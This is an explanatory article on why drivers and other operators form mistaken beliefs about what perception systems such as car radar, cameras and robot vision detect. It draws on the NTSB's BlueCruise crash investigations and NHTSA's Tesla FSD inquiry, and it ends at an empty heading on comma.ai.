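# How human operators form mistaken models of what a perception system notices

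## What a perception system detects and what its operator believes

A perception system is the combination of sensors and software that turns images or other signals into detections, labels or diagnoses. Examples include the radar and camera of a car that keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, the sensors and object recogniser of a household robot, and the program that marks suspected tumours on a scan. The operator is the person who supervises, uses or audits the system, such as a driver, a robot's user, a radiologist or a safety inspector. Operators seldom have access to what the software computes, so they have to guess what it has detected from the scene and the machine's behaviour.

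A driver's wrong guess about what the system detects can matter within seconds, especially under Level 2 automation. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale of driving automation US regulators use, defines Level 2 as driver assistance that both steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act. Some Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, allow hands-free driving on certain motorways, but drivers must still watch for both road hazards and failures of the automation. They therefore need some idea of where the automation is likely to fail.

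### One stopped car, from signal to brake

Suppose a car under Level 2 automation is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) on a motorway, and another car is stopped in its lane. The radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, its horizontal direction and how fast the gap is closing. Conventional car radar gives almost no information about height, according to *4D Millimeter-Wave Radar in Autonomous Driving* (2023). The same survey rates ordinary cameras as moderate at measuring height but low at measuring distance, and cameras do not measure speed directly.

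The radar's processing discards information. *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes how software usually converts the raw signal into maps of echo strength over distance, direction and speed, picks out the peaks as probable targets, and turns them into a sparse cloud of points. An echo too weak to form a peak does not reach any later stage.

Software then has to separate moving objects from stationary ones, which is harder when the radar is itself moving. *RadarTrack* (2025) sets out the geometry. A stationary object at an angle θ from the car's direction of travel approaches at *v* cos θ, where *v* is the car's speed. Dividing the measured speed by cos θ therefore gives *v* for every stationary object. In the motorway scene, the stopped car dead ahead closes at 30 metres per second and a signpost 20 degrees to the side closes at 28.2, and both work out at 30. A lorry ahead doing 20 closes at only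 10, so the software can tell that it is moving. The same test groups the stopped car with the signposts, guard rails and bridges.

A radar that doesn't measure height has trouble telling a sign gantry that the car can pass under from an object that it will hit. Many cars combine radar and camera data, a step known as fusion. The camera may show which kind of object is ahead, but it is less useful in the dark and at a distance. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford's automatic emergency braking needs high confidence from radar and camera together. In one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the board examined, the fused system registered a stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to brake.

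In the next stage, tracking, the software links detections from successive moments into one object with a history. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists the characteristic errors of these stages, including misplacing an object, mislabeling it, and confusing the identities of two tracked objects. An object's history can affect how the system classifies it. Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed and following distance, treats a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never interpreted it as moving. The driver behind sees a stopped car whether the sensors followed it as it braked to a halt or it was already standing when it came into range, but only the second counts as stationary under this definition.

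Each stage also passes on less information than it had. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that in modular designs, which have separate components for detection, tracking and prediction, the components often exchange only a few descriptors such as position, velocity and distance. *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds that they rarely pass on their uncertainty, so a doubtful detection may reach the planning software looking like a certain one, or not reach it at all. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists hand-written filters as another weak point. End-to-end systems, whose developers train the stages jointly, are meant to avoid these bottlenecks, though in January 2026 *Li-ViP3D++* described the shift to such systems as still in its early stages. Advocates of modular designs reply that theirs make it easier to trace an error to its source,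 which helps anyone trying to learn what a system missed.

### Why a car may ignore an obstacle it has detected

A system may correctly detect a vehicle and still not brake for it. The NTSB reports that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles, even ones it has detected, when the car is travelling above 65 mph. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), a defect file from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford's reason is that the sensors may mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking without cause endangers the traffic behind. Such mistakes are more likely at higher speeds because the system must pick its target from further away.

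To see why designers worry about false braking, suppose a car passes 1,000 bridges and gantries for every stopped vehicle it meets in its lane, and its software mistakes one in a hundred of those structures for an obstacle. The car will brake unnecessarily ten times for each real emergency. Real evidence is limited. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites test data from the company comma.ai in which overhead structures set off two of ten automatic braking events, and a survey of Tesla customers who reported similar "phantom braking". Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the error occurred outside the laboratory.

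Other manufacturers have made similar choices. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, a page from the 2013 S60 manual, warned that adaptive cruise control did not brake for slow or stationary vehicles. By 2018 the rule depended on speed. Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, from the V90's manual, describes what happens when the vehicle ahead moves away and reveals a stationary one. The V90 brakes below about 30 km/h, but above that speed it ignores the stationary vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions*, from a 2023 manual, has the same warning and extends it to Pilot Assist, which also steers. Drivers can learn the rule from these pages, whereas Ford's manual had general warnings about cruise control but, the NTSB found, did not mention the cut-off at 65 mph.

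Newer "4D" radar also measures height, which should help it tell a gantry from a car, although height does not by itself make a distant detection certain. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a field that has moved from detecting vehicles to reconstructing whole scenes. A US standard that most new light vehicles must meet from September 2029 requires emergency braking to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to 90.1 mph, the system must activate but need not prevent the collision. The standard does not specify whether cruise control should slow the car earlier, so drivers may still find that their cars approach an obstacle at full speed and brake late.

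### Mental models and four ways of being wrong

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system does, under which conditions and why. *Human Factors Guidelines Report 3* (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Dutch road authority, traces the usual definition to Rouse and Morris (1986), who described mental models as the mechanisms people use to explain what a system is doing and predict what it will do next. On this account, a mental model needs at least a set of rules, such as "if I press this button, the system comes on", and a set of state variables, such as whether cruise control is off, on stand-by or active. People revise the model when the system behaves differently from what they expected, so a driver who has never approached a stopped car at speed has had no occasion to revise their beliefs about what the system does in that situation.

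Four mistaken beliefs about perception are worth keeping apart:

- The operator believes that the system detects what it misses. A driver assumes that the car has registered the stopped vehicle ahead, when the camera has not recognised it and the radar has filed its echo with the roadside clutter.
- The operator believes that the system misses what it detects. A driver brakes by hand for every slow lorry, although cruise control has been following the lorry all along.
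- The operator believes that the system uses a cue it does not use. People recognise a stopped car at night largely by looming, the growth of its image as they approach. A driver may suppose that cruise control does the same, and so fail to foresee that it could treat a car that has just stopped differently from one that was standing there all the time.
- The operator believes that the system will act on whatever it detects. Ford's speed cut-off makes this false for the car on the motorway, even if every sensor has registered it.

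Drivers cannot easily tell whether a car failed to detect an obstacle or detected it but did not respond. Many Ford owners complained to the company or to NHTSA that cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, and often called this unexpected. Their surprise is equally consistent with believing that the car would detect the vehicle and with believing that detection guarantees braking. NHTSA summarises the complaints as allegations that the system failed to "detect and/or respond". The distinction matters for the remedy, because better sensors will not help if the car is programmed to ignore what they detect.

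Drivers can also be mistaken about whether a system is on. A driver may understand exactly how cruise control treats stationary vehicles and still believe it is active when it is on stand-by. Human-factors researchers use the term "mode awareness" for knowing which mode a system is in. BlueCruise has a hands-free and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon, and on the cars in the NTSB's investigation a driver could switch off emergency braking and leave BlueCruise running. Some owners do not even know that their car has a given system. In a Dutch survey cited by Souman and colleagues, this was true of 65 to 83% of owners for four common assistance systems.

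### Tools meant to correct the belief

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which an explanation method attributes the model's output. In the camera image of the stopped car, it might colour the car's rear red. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, cites a basic limitation of such maps, which is that they show where a model attends but not what it does with the information there. The car's rear could be red whether the model labelled it "vehicle" or "road sign".

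Example-based explanations show the operator other images to reveal the pattern in the model's answers. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) selects a few images from the training data using a mathematical model of the person who will learn from them. Written explanations give a reason in ordinary language and may come from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A fluent reason may not be the true one, so researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how well it reflects what the model actually used, from its plausibility, how convincing it seems to a person.

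Live displays, by contrast, show detections as they happen, for instance with an icon for the vehicle ahead. Souman and colleagues list this among the properties of adaptive cruise control that users rate well. A missing icon can correct the belief that the system has detected the stopped car. But an icon that appears might strengthen the belief that the car will brake, which would be the more dangerous mistake above Ford's threshold. A saliency map would not reveal the threshold either, because the system applies the rule after the image model has finished.

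### Measuring belief, confidence and reliance

Researchers can test whether a tool has improved someone's mental model by asking the person to predict the system's output. Fidelity is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the person predicts correctly. Sensitivity is the share of the system's correct outputs that the person predicts, and specificity is the share of its mistakes that the person predicts. (In medicine, these terms usually describe how well a test separates the sick from the healthy.) The example below uses invented counts for two operators who each predict whether a system will report a vehicle in the same 100 road scenes. The system is right in 80 scenes and wrong in 20.

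| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs predicted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| System's mistakes predicted | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fidelity | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |

Operator A assumes that the system is always right and so would foresee none of the 20 failures, while Operator B foresees most of them. Both have the same fidelity because fidelity is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the system's accuracy: 0.8 × sensitivity + 0.2 × specificity. If the system were right 99% of the time, Operator A's assumption would give a fidelity of 99% without any knowledge of when the system fails. A rise in fidelity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether sensitivity or specificity has risen.

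None of these figures measures how sure people are or what they do. Confidence is usually self-reported, and it can change on its own. Müller notes that saliency maps often raised people's stated trust in a system without improving the joint performance of person and system. Reliance is measured by observing behaviour. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) measured belief and behaviour separately in 78 drivers in a simulator. One group received detailed instruction about adaptive cruise control and scored 93% on a test of how it behaves; the other received only the basics and scored 66%. Yet at a work zone to which the system did not respond, both groups were equally likely to switch it off, so the share who did so did not reflect the gap in their knowledge. The less informed drivers did switch it off later.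 When the system did slow for a vehicle ahead, the better-informed drivers switched it off more often. The experimenters had sorted the drivers by a screening questionnaire, so instruction may not have been the only difference between the groups.

Operators who understand a system well can still overrely on it, meaning they depend on it more than its performance in the situation warrants. The NTSB attributed the distraction of the driver in one of the BlueCruise crashes to overreliance on the system, even though it found evidence that he understood what the system could and could not do.

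## Theories of why people misjudge what a machine sees

A driver may expect cruise control to brake for a stopped car for several reasons. She may assume that her car sees what she sees. The product's name or human-like design may have led her to credit it with abilities it lacks. Or she may be generalising from months in which the car slowed down whenever it needed to. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of error. If people project their own perception onto the machine, they should make the mistake on the first day. If they learn the belief from uneventful use, it should grow stronger with every trip. If names or appearance are responsible, the belief should weaken when a manufacturer changes them.

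### The perceptual belief problem

A perceptual belief is what a robot or other system takes to be present, given what its sensors have registered. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), Thellman and Ziemke argued that people cannot explain a robot's behaviour without knowing its perceptual beliefs, and that most people who deal with robots do not understand robot perception well enough to work them out.

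People ordinarily explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. They might say that Anna went to the cupboard because she wanted a cup and believed the cups were there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behaviour this way the "intentional stance", and people take it towards robots too. Suppose someone asks a household robot for the cup on the table, and it drives to the cupboard instead. It may have failed to detect the cup, classified it as a bowl, or detected it correctly and followed a rule to fetch only clean ones. The user could move the cup into view, rephrase the request or change the rule, but cannot tell which will help without knowing what the robot registered. This ignorance can also be dangerous. Thellman and Ziemke (2020) point out in *Do You See what I See?* that someone who believes a robot has noticed them will expect it to avoid them.

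People can still misjudge what a robot sees even when it explains itself. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that a robot's explanations must refer to objects in terms that let people identify them. "I was avoiding the obstacle" is little help to a listener who cannot see anything the robot might have taken for an obstacle.

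Although Thellman and Ziemke present this as a problem for social robotics, it applies equally to the driver behind a stopped car. Their claim is stronger for explaining a system's behaviour than for predicting it. A Ford owner who has learned that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speeds can usually predict what it will do without knowing what the radar registered. The exception is a car that the sensors followed as it braked to a halt, because the software does not count it as stationary.

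The argument explains why misjudging perception matters but does not predict which mistakes people will make. Thellman and Ziemke call for research on that question, and their 2020 eye-tracking experiments with a robot gave some support to projection.

### Projecting one's own perception

Belief projection is the assumption that a system will see and classify a scene as one would oneself. Thellman and de Graaf trace the habit to experience with living beings, from which people first learn to build mental models. The assumption usually works with other people, because two people looking out of the same window see much the same street.

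People who project their own perception onto a machine are likely to misjudge it in both directions. They would overestimate it where human sight is better and underestimate it where its sensors register something that people cannot, such as the exact speed of a lorry approaching in fog. They would also assume that it uses the same cues they do, such as looming. How much harm this does depends on how closely the machine's errors resemble human ones.

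The resemblance is imperfect in recent vision-language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

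An operator who can answer every question and assumes the model will too is like Operator A in the earlier example. For the five best models, her fidelity on single tries would be 96% to 98%, but her specificity would be zero.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including errors about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). That share was disproportionately high, since 58% of the exam questions had images. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, whereas a person who suspects a miscount can usually count again.

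These figures provide limited evidence about projection because of how the researchers chose the questions. At least one of five models had to get each starting question wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. The question also had to be simple and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd, a criterion that Kelly and colleagues call "Shock Value". They then built a family of four related questions from each one they used. The exam is therefore a collection of cases in which projection had already failed for some model. It shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are among easy questions. The selection also relied on reviewers to judge what would surprise people, instead of asking people to predict the models' answers.

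*HumanSightBench* (2026) instead selects tasks that people can solve, regardless of how models perform on them. Its 2,876 questions range from reading text in images to visual tracking. Models showed consistent weaknesses on these questions too, so selecting for failure does not fully explain the models' errors. Neither benchmark tests the detectors in cars, which have a narrower job and different sensors, so the error rates do not apply to them.

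### When projection is a sensible guide

People can often predict a machine's errors from their own when the same conditions make a task hard for both. Darkness and distance make a stopped car harder for both a driver and a camera to recognise, so a driver can correctly expect the camera to recognise cars less reliably on an unlit road. The same expectation would be mistaken for radar, which does not need light.

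Text quizzes provide a useful comparison. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered 60% of French trivia questions correctly at beginner level, 52% at the middle level and 48% at expert level. The difficulty labels would have helped a person somewhat to predict where the models would fail. But on topics the models knew little about, their accuracy stayed close to chance at every level. Five French speakers who answered questions on the models' easiest and hardest topics did gradually worse as the difficulty rose. Anyone judging by human performance would have expected the models to answer at least the easy questions correctly on an unfamiliar topic.

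Projection may therefore work better for ranking conditions by difficulty than for finding easy cases that a machine gets wrong. Trivia questions differ from road scenes, but the 2021 work on Bayesian teaching measured belief projection directly, using an image classifier.

### Human-like cues and product names

Some designs may encourage projection. Thellman and Ziemke write in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that it is well known that people anthropomorphise robots, or interpret and explain them in human terms. The book *Trust in robots* suggests that people may apply the same social rules of thumb to robots as to each other. It adds that the difference between trusting a machine and trusting a person may blur as robots look and behave more like people.

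Suppose a robot has eyes painted on its head and a camera in its chest. A user who wants to show it a cup may hold the cup up to the painted eyes, outside the camera's view. If the robot's appearance causes this mistake, people should make it less often with a plain box containing the same camera. Projection alone would lead people to misjudge the box too, so an experimenter has to vary the appearance and keep the sensors constant to separate the two causes.

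In an online study of 155 people that Thellman and de Graaf described in 2023, 19% attributed a humanoid robot's behaviour to the robot's belief that someone was deceiving it. Robots of this kind arguably have no such beliefs about other minds, so these participants overestimated its abilities. Because the study used only one robot, it does not show how much the robot's human shape contributed to this error.

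Product names might have a similar effect. "Autopilot", Tesla's name for a driver-assistance system, could lead a buyer to expect a car that drives itself, while "Pilot Assist" sounds more like a helper. Neither name indicates which objects the system detects, so a name like "Autopilot" should raise expectations generally, whereas projection should produce specific mistakes about things that people see and machines miss. Researchers could test the effect of names by describing the same system to two groups under different names and asking each group what the system would detect.

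### Learning from success

Uneventful use can make a driver confident without teaching her where the system fails. Suppose a new owner starts with a uniform prior on how often cruise control fails to slow for a car ahead, meaning she considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* approaches with *f* failures, Bayes' rule gives an expected failure rate of (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

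The owner now approaches moving cars 500 times, and her car slows down every time. If she treats all cars as one class, her expected failure rate falls to 1 in 502, or about 0.2%. If she treats stationary cars as a separate class, her expected failure rate for them is still 1 in 2 because she has no observations of them. That figure reflects complete ignorance, not a belief that the system fails half the time.

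The last row of the table adds one case, in which the system fails to slow for a stationary car and the driver brakes in time.

| Expected failure rate for a stationary car | All cars in one class | Stationary cars in a separate class |
|---|---|---|
| Before any approach | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| After 500 safe approaches to moving cars | 1 in 502 | 1 in 2 |
| After one failure at a stationary car | about 1 in 250 | 2 in 3 |

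The driver with one class can dismiss the failure as a fluke, because her expected failure rate is still only 0.4%. For the other driver, the same failure is strong evidence that the system does not handle stationary cars. Showing drivers a failure should therefore teach them much more if they also learn which kind of situation it represents.

The arithmetic does not determine which classes people use, and projection may influence their choice. People see stopped and moving cars alike as cars, and may assume the system does too. Even a driver who treats stopped cars as a separate class may define that class wrongly. If her Ford follows another car to a halt in a queue, that is no evidence of how it responds to cars that were already stationary when they came into range. Similarly, a Volvo V90 braking for a stationary car in slow town traffic is no evidence of what it will do on the motorway.

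Careful drivers may also miss evidence, because someone who always brakes early for a stopped car never finds out what cruise control would have done.

Real owners seldom start with a uniform prior, because they have read advertisements, talked to the dealer or driven other cars. If a driver treats all cars as one class, 500 successes would outweigh most starting beliefs. But a driver who treats stationary cars as a separate class has only a starting belief about them, so a mistake that came from projection could survive years of trouble-free driving.

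### Predictive processing

*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) places this kind of learning within predictive processing, a general theory of the brain. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register and responds to any difference between the prediction and the input, known as prediction error. A driver following another car at a steady distance predicts that its image will stay the same size. If the car ahead slows down, its image grows, which is called looming, and the driver can remove the error by accepting that the gap is closing, by braking, or both.

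Experience gradually tunes these predictions. Regular users of adaptive cruise control come to expect the looming that occurs as the system slows for a vehicle ahead. If the system fails to respond, the first moments may look normal, and the driver has no prediction error to act on until the looming lasts longer than expected. Engström and colleagues describe a near-crash without automation that fits this pattern. A driver did not slow down as she approached a truck that was leaving the road, presumably because she expected it to be gone in time, but another vehicle had blocked its exit. An investigator could easily mistake such a late reaction for distraction. The theory implies that even attentive drivers may brake late when automation fails, so test-track crashes by drivers with their eyes on the road are especially informative.

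Predictions also differ in precision (the inverse of their variance), which corresponds to how certain they are. Engström and colleagues suggest treating trust in automation as the precision of a driver's predictions about it. Overreliance can then arise in two ways.

The prediction may be wrong. Swedish and Finnish drivers turning right had learned to look mainly to the left, where other traffic usually came from. Summala and Räsänen concluded from roadside observations that this habit contributed to collisions with cyclists arriving from the right on two-way cycle lanes. Or the prediction may be right on average but held too confidently. If a steering system is unreliable on snow, a driver who rarely meets snow may be too confident that it will cope.

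High precision also weakens the incentive to watch the road, because on this account people look around to reduce uncertainty. A driver who feels certain may therefore miss the small hesitations that could have made her less certain.

Low precision can have the opposite effect. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, crashes fell and took two years to return to their earlier level. Engström and colleagues attribute the fall to drivers taking more care because they no longer trusted their predictions. Similarly, new users of automation might wrongly believe that the car detects everything they see, but still watch it closely because they hold that belief with little confidence.

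Engström and colleagues recommend giving drivers clear feedback on the state of the automation, so that they can learn its limits without experiencing a failure. On their account, a display that shows when the system is approaching a limit should work better than one that only shows whether it is on.

The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment on automation. Researchers can also explain almost any surprise at the wheel afterwards as a badly tuned prediction, so the theory is easier to test when they know what a driver has experienced and specify in advance which failures should surprise her. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues later criticised existing models of how drivers adapt for lacking computational rigour or covering only specific scenarios. Their own computational model covers how drivers manage uncertainty, not what they believe about automation.

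## Crash investigations and defect files

Crash investigators can sometimes establish, to within a fraction of a second, when a driver was looking at the road or away from it. It is harder to find out what the driver believed, because cars do not record it and drivers may forget it, refuse an interview or have legal reasons to describe it in a certain way. The two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated illustrate the difference.

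### Two BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone at 72.4 mph. The crashes killed three people. According to the cars' recorders, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered to avoid the collision in either crash.

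Investigators know much more about what the Philadelphia car detected. Two seconds before impact, its sensors were tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. They then registered no vehicle ahead for about a second, although the nearer stopped car was less than 65 metres away. At 0.4 seconds before impact, they registered a stationary vehicle, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. The camera on its own never reported a threat. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing, so the NTSB could not establish whether the sensors had detected the Honda.

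Both drivers had time to see the danger. The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds on a lit road, and a motorist ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it. The Philadelphia driver had about five seconds of view at the Ford's speed, or less if the swerving car blocked it.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
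| Gaze in the last 5 seconds | About 4 seconds on the console, 1 on the road | Forward throughout, but probably at a phone |
| System's assessment of the driver | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Alcohol | Police found no signs | Estimated at about twice the legal threshold |
| Experience with the car | Owner, 11,970 miles on the odometer | Unknown |
| Driver's account | Saw "a black thing" | Car was in "auto drive" |

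### What the driver monitoring missed

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. It gives a first alert after the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the console for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each glance at the road reset the timer.

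The NTSB compared this with the requirements for top safety ratings from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Those requirements also count repeated short glances away from the road, and only a two-second look back at the road resets the timer. None of the driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to reset it.

An image taken two seconds before the Philadelphia crash showed the driver holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another person in the same position in a Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen, because its camera could not see anything between the wheel and the glass.

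Driver monitoring is a perception system, and drivers can misjudge it too. A driver who receives no alert may conclude that she is watching the road closely enough. Both drivers received alerts in the last half minute, then no more, but the NTSB's evidence does not show whether either drew that conclusion.

### Overreliance as an inference from behaviour

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The agency describes overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. This describes behaviour, so investigators can apply it without knowing what a driver believed.

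The NTSB based its San Antonio finding on the driver's glances, the earlier alerts and evidence that he understood the system's functions and limitations. He had bought the car new and showed knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford's representatives. He declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer, and the agency's report does not state what he expected the car to do about a stopped vehicle.

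He may have thought that it would brake. Or he may have known that it might not, but considered a stopped car very unlikely on a quiet motorway or trusted his short glances to reveal one. In that case he misjudged the road or his own eyesight, and better information about the car would not have corrected the mistake. A laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB cites, makes this plausible. When only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, people who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

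It is also unclear which limitations he understood. The owner's manual left out the 65 mph cut-off for cruise control, and its description of emergency braking could have misled a careful reader. According to the manual, the system detected moving and stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though its detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night. But Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current radar and camera systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

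The evidence for overreliance is weaker in Philadelphia, where the driver had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum. The NTSB converted this to a blood level and adjusted for the time since the crash, estimating that the driver had 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre of blood when it happened. Pennsylvania's legal threshold is 0.08. Cannabis may have added to the driver's impairment.

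A driver that drunk could have hit the stopped cars without any automation, and alcohol may also help explain why she was speeding and using a phone. The NTSB inferred overreliance from an earlier alert and from the position of the phone, which would not trigger another alert. She may have learned to hold the phone there to avoid alerts, or she may have held it there because it was convenient.

The NTSB's wording reflects some of this uncertainty. It attributed her disengagement "at least partially" to overreliance and complacency, and its summary of the probable cause lists alcohol first. The NTSB (2026) press release, by contrast, led with the finding that overreliance contributed to both crashes. The full report states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, although investigators could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had.

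San Antonio is therefore the better evidence that a sober, experienced owner can stop watching the road. In some earlier cases, the NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged because they failed to respond to an obvious hazard. That inference can be wrong, since attentive drivers have also crashed on a test track when they expected the automation to act.

### What drivers said afterwards

Drivers' accounts can supply information that the recorders lack, but they need checking. The San Antonio driver told police that the Honda had no lights on, according to KSAT's *NTSB says 'overreliance' of a semi-autonomous vehicle caused 2024 deadly crash* (2026). Police video showed its tail lights and a hazard light working after the crash, and a stretched bulb filament indicated that a brake or parking light was on at impact. The motorist who had avoided the Honda did not remember any lights either,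 so the driver may have been honestly mistaken. The driver also told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but the gaze data contradict this.

George McGee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. In 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned one-third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the damages came to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

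McGee testified about what he had believed, and the BlueCruise investigation lacks such a statement. But he testified long after the crash, when he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, so the crash is a poor test of whether Autopilot would otherwise have braked. The verdict settled who was liable, but it does not show how many other drivers shared his expectation.

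Crash investigators first have to establish who was controlling the car. In a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator fully (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

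The driver may have been confused about which mode the vehicle was in, pressed the wrong pedal or given police an incomplete account. None of these would be a mistaken belief about what the cameras detect. Without the pedal data, his statement could have made the crash look like another failure of machine perception.

### Tesla's investigation and failures without a warning

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, can detect when its camera view is impaired. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other vehicles. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust have degraded the camera image. The alleged defect is that this software fails to detect the degraded image and warn the driver appropriately.

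NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

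Drivers gain confidence in the system over uneventful drives, and a failure without a warning does not correct that confidence. If the cameras are impaired for a minute and no obstacle appears, the driver counts this as another success, even though the system is weakest in those conditions.

The missing warning can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cameras are impaired on one in ten hazy stretches of road and the car never gives a false warning. If a driver thinks the car warns of 95% of impairments, then when no warning comes she should lower her estimate of the chance of impairment from 10% to about 0.6%. If the car warns of only 20%, the true chance is about 8%. Her reasoning is sound, but she overestimates how often the car warns of impairments, and she won't discover this from uneventful drives.

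Drivers can see fog and may guess that it is impairing the cameras. Glare is harder to judge because it can affect a camera and a driver's eyes differently, so a driver who sees the road well may have no reason to suspect that glare is impairing the system.

NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July 2026 that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). These are separate mistakes, because a driver could know that she must supervise the car and still not realise that its cameras had stopped registering the vehicle ahead. The agency's statement is cautious and based on the reported circumstances of the crashes.

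In its letter, NHTSA asks for evidence that would bear more directly on drivers' beliefs. Tesla must supply its assessment of how well consumers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility, along with any research behind it. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether each of 15 public statements is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. The statements include a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and one by the company that it can drive in whiteouts. The letter does not show that any driver in the nine crashes had read them.

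Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The company began developing an update to its detection software in June 2024, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In April 2025 Tesla announced a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare, but by March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. Newsday reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the upgraded investigation. NHTSA had not announced a recall when it sent the July letter, and Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

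### The comma.ai inquiry

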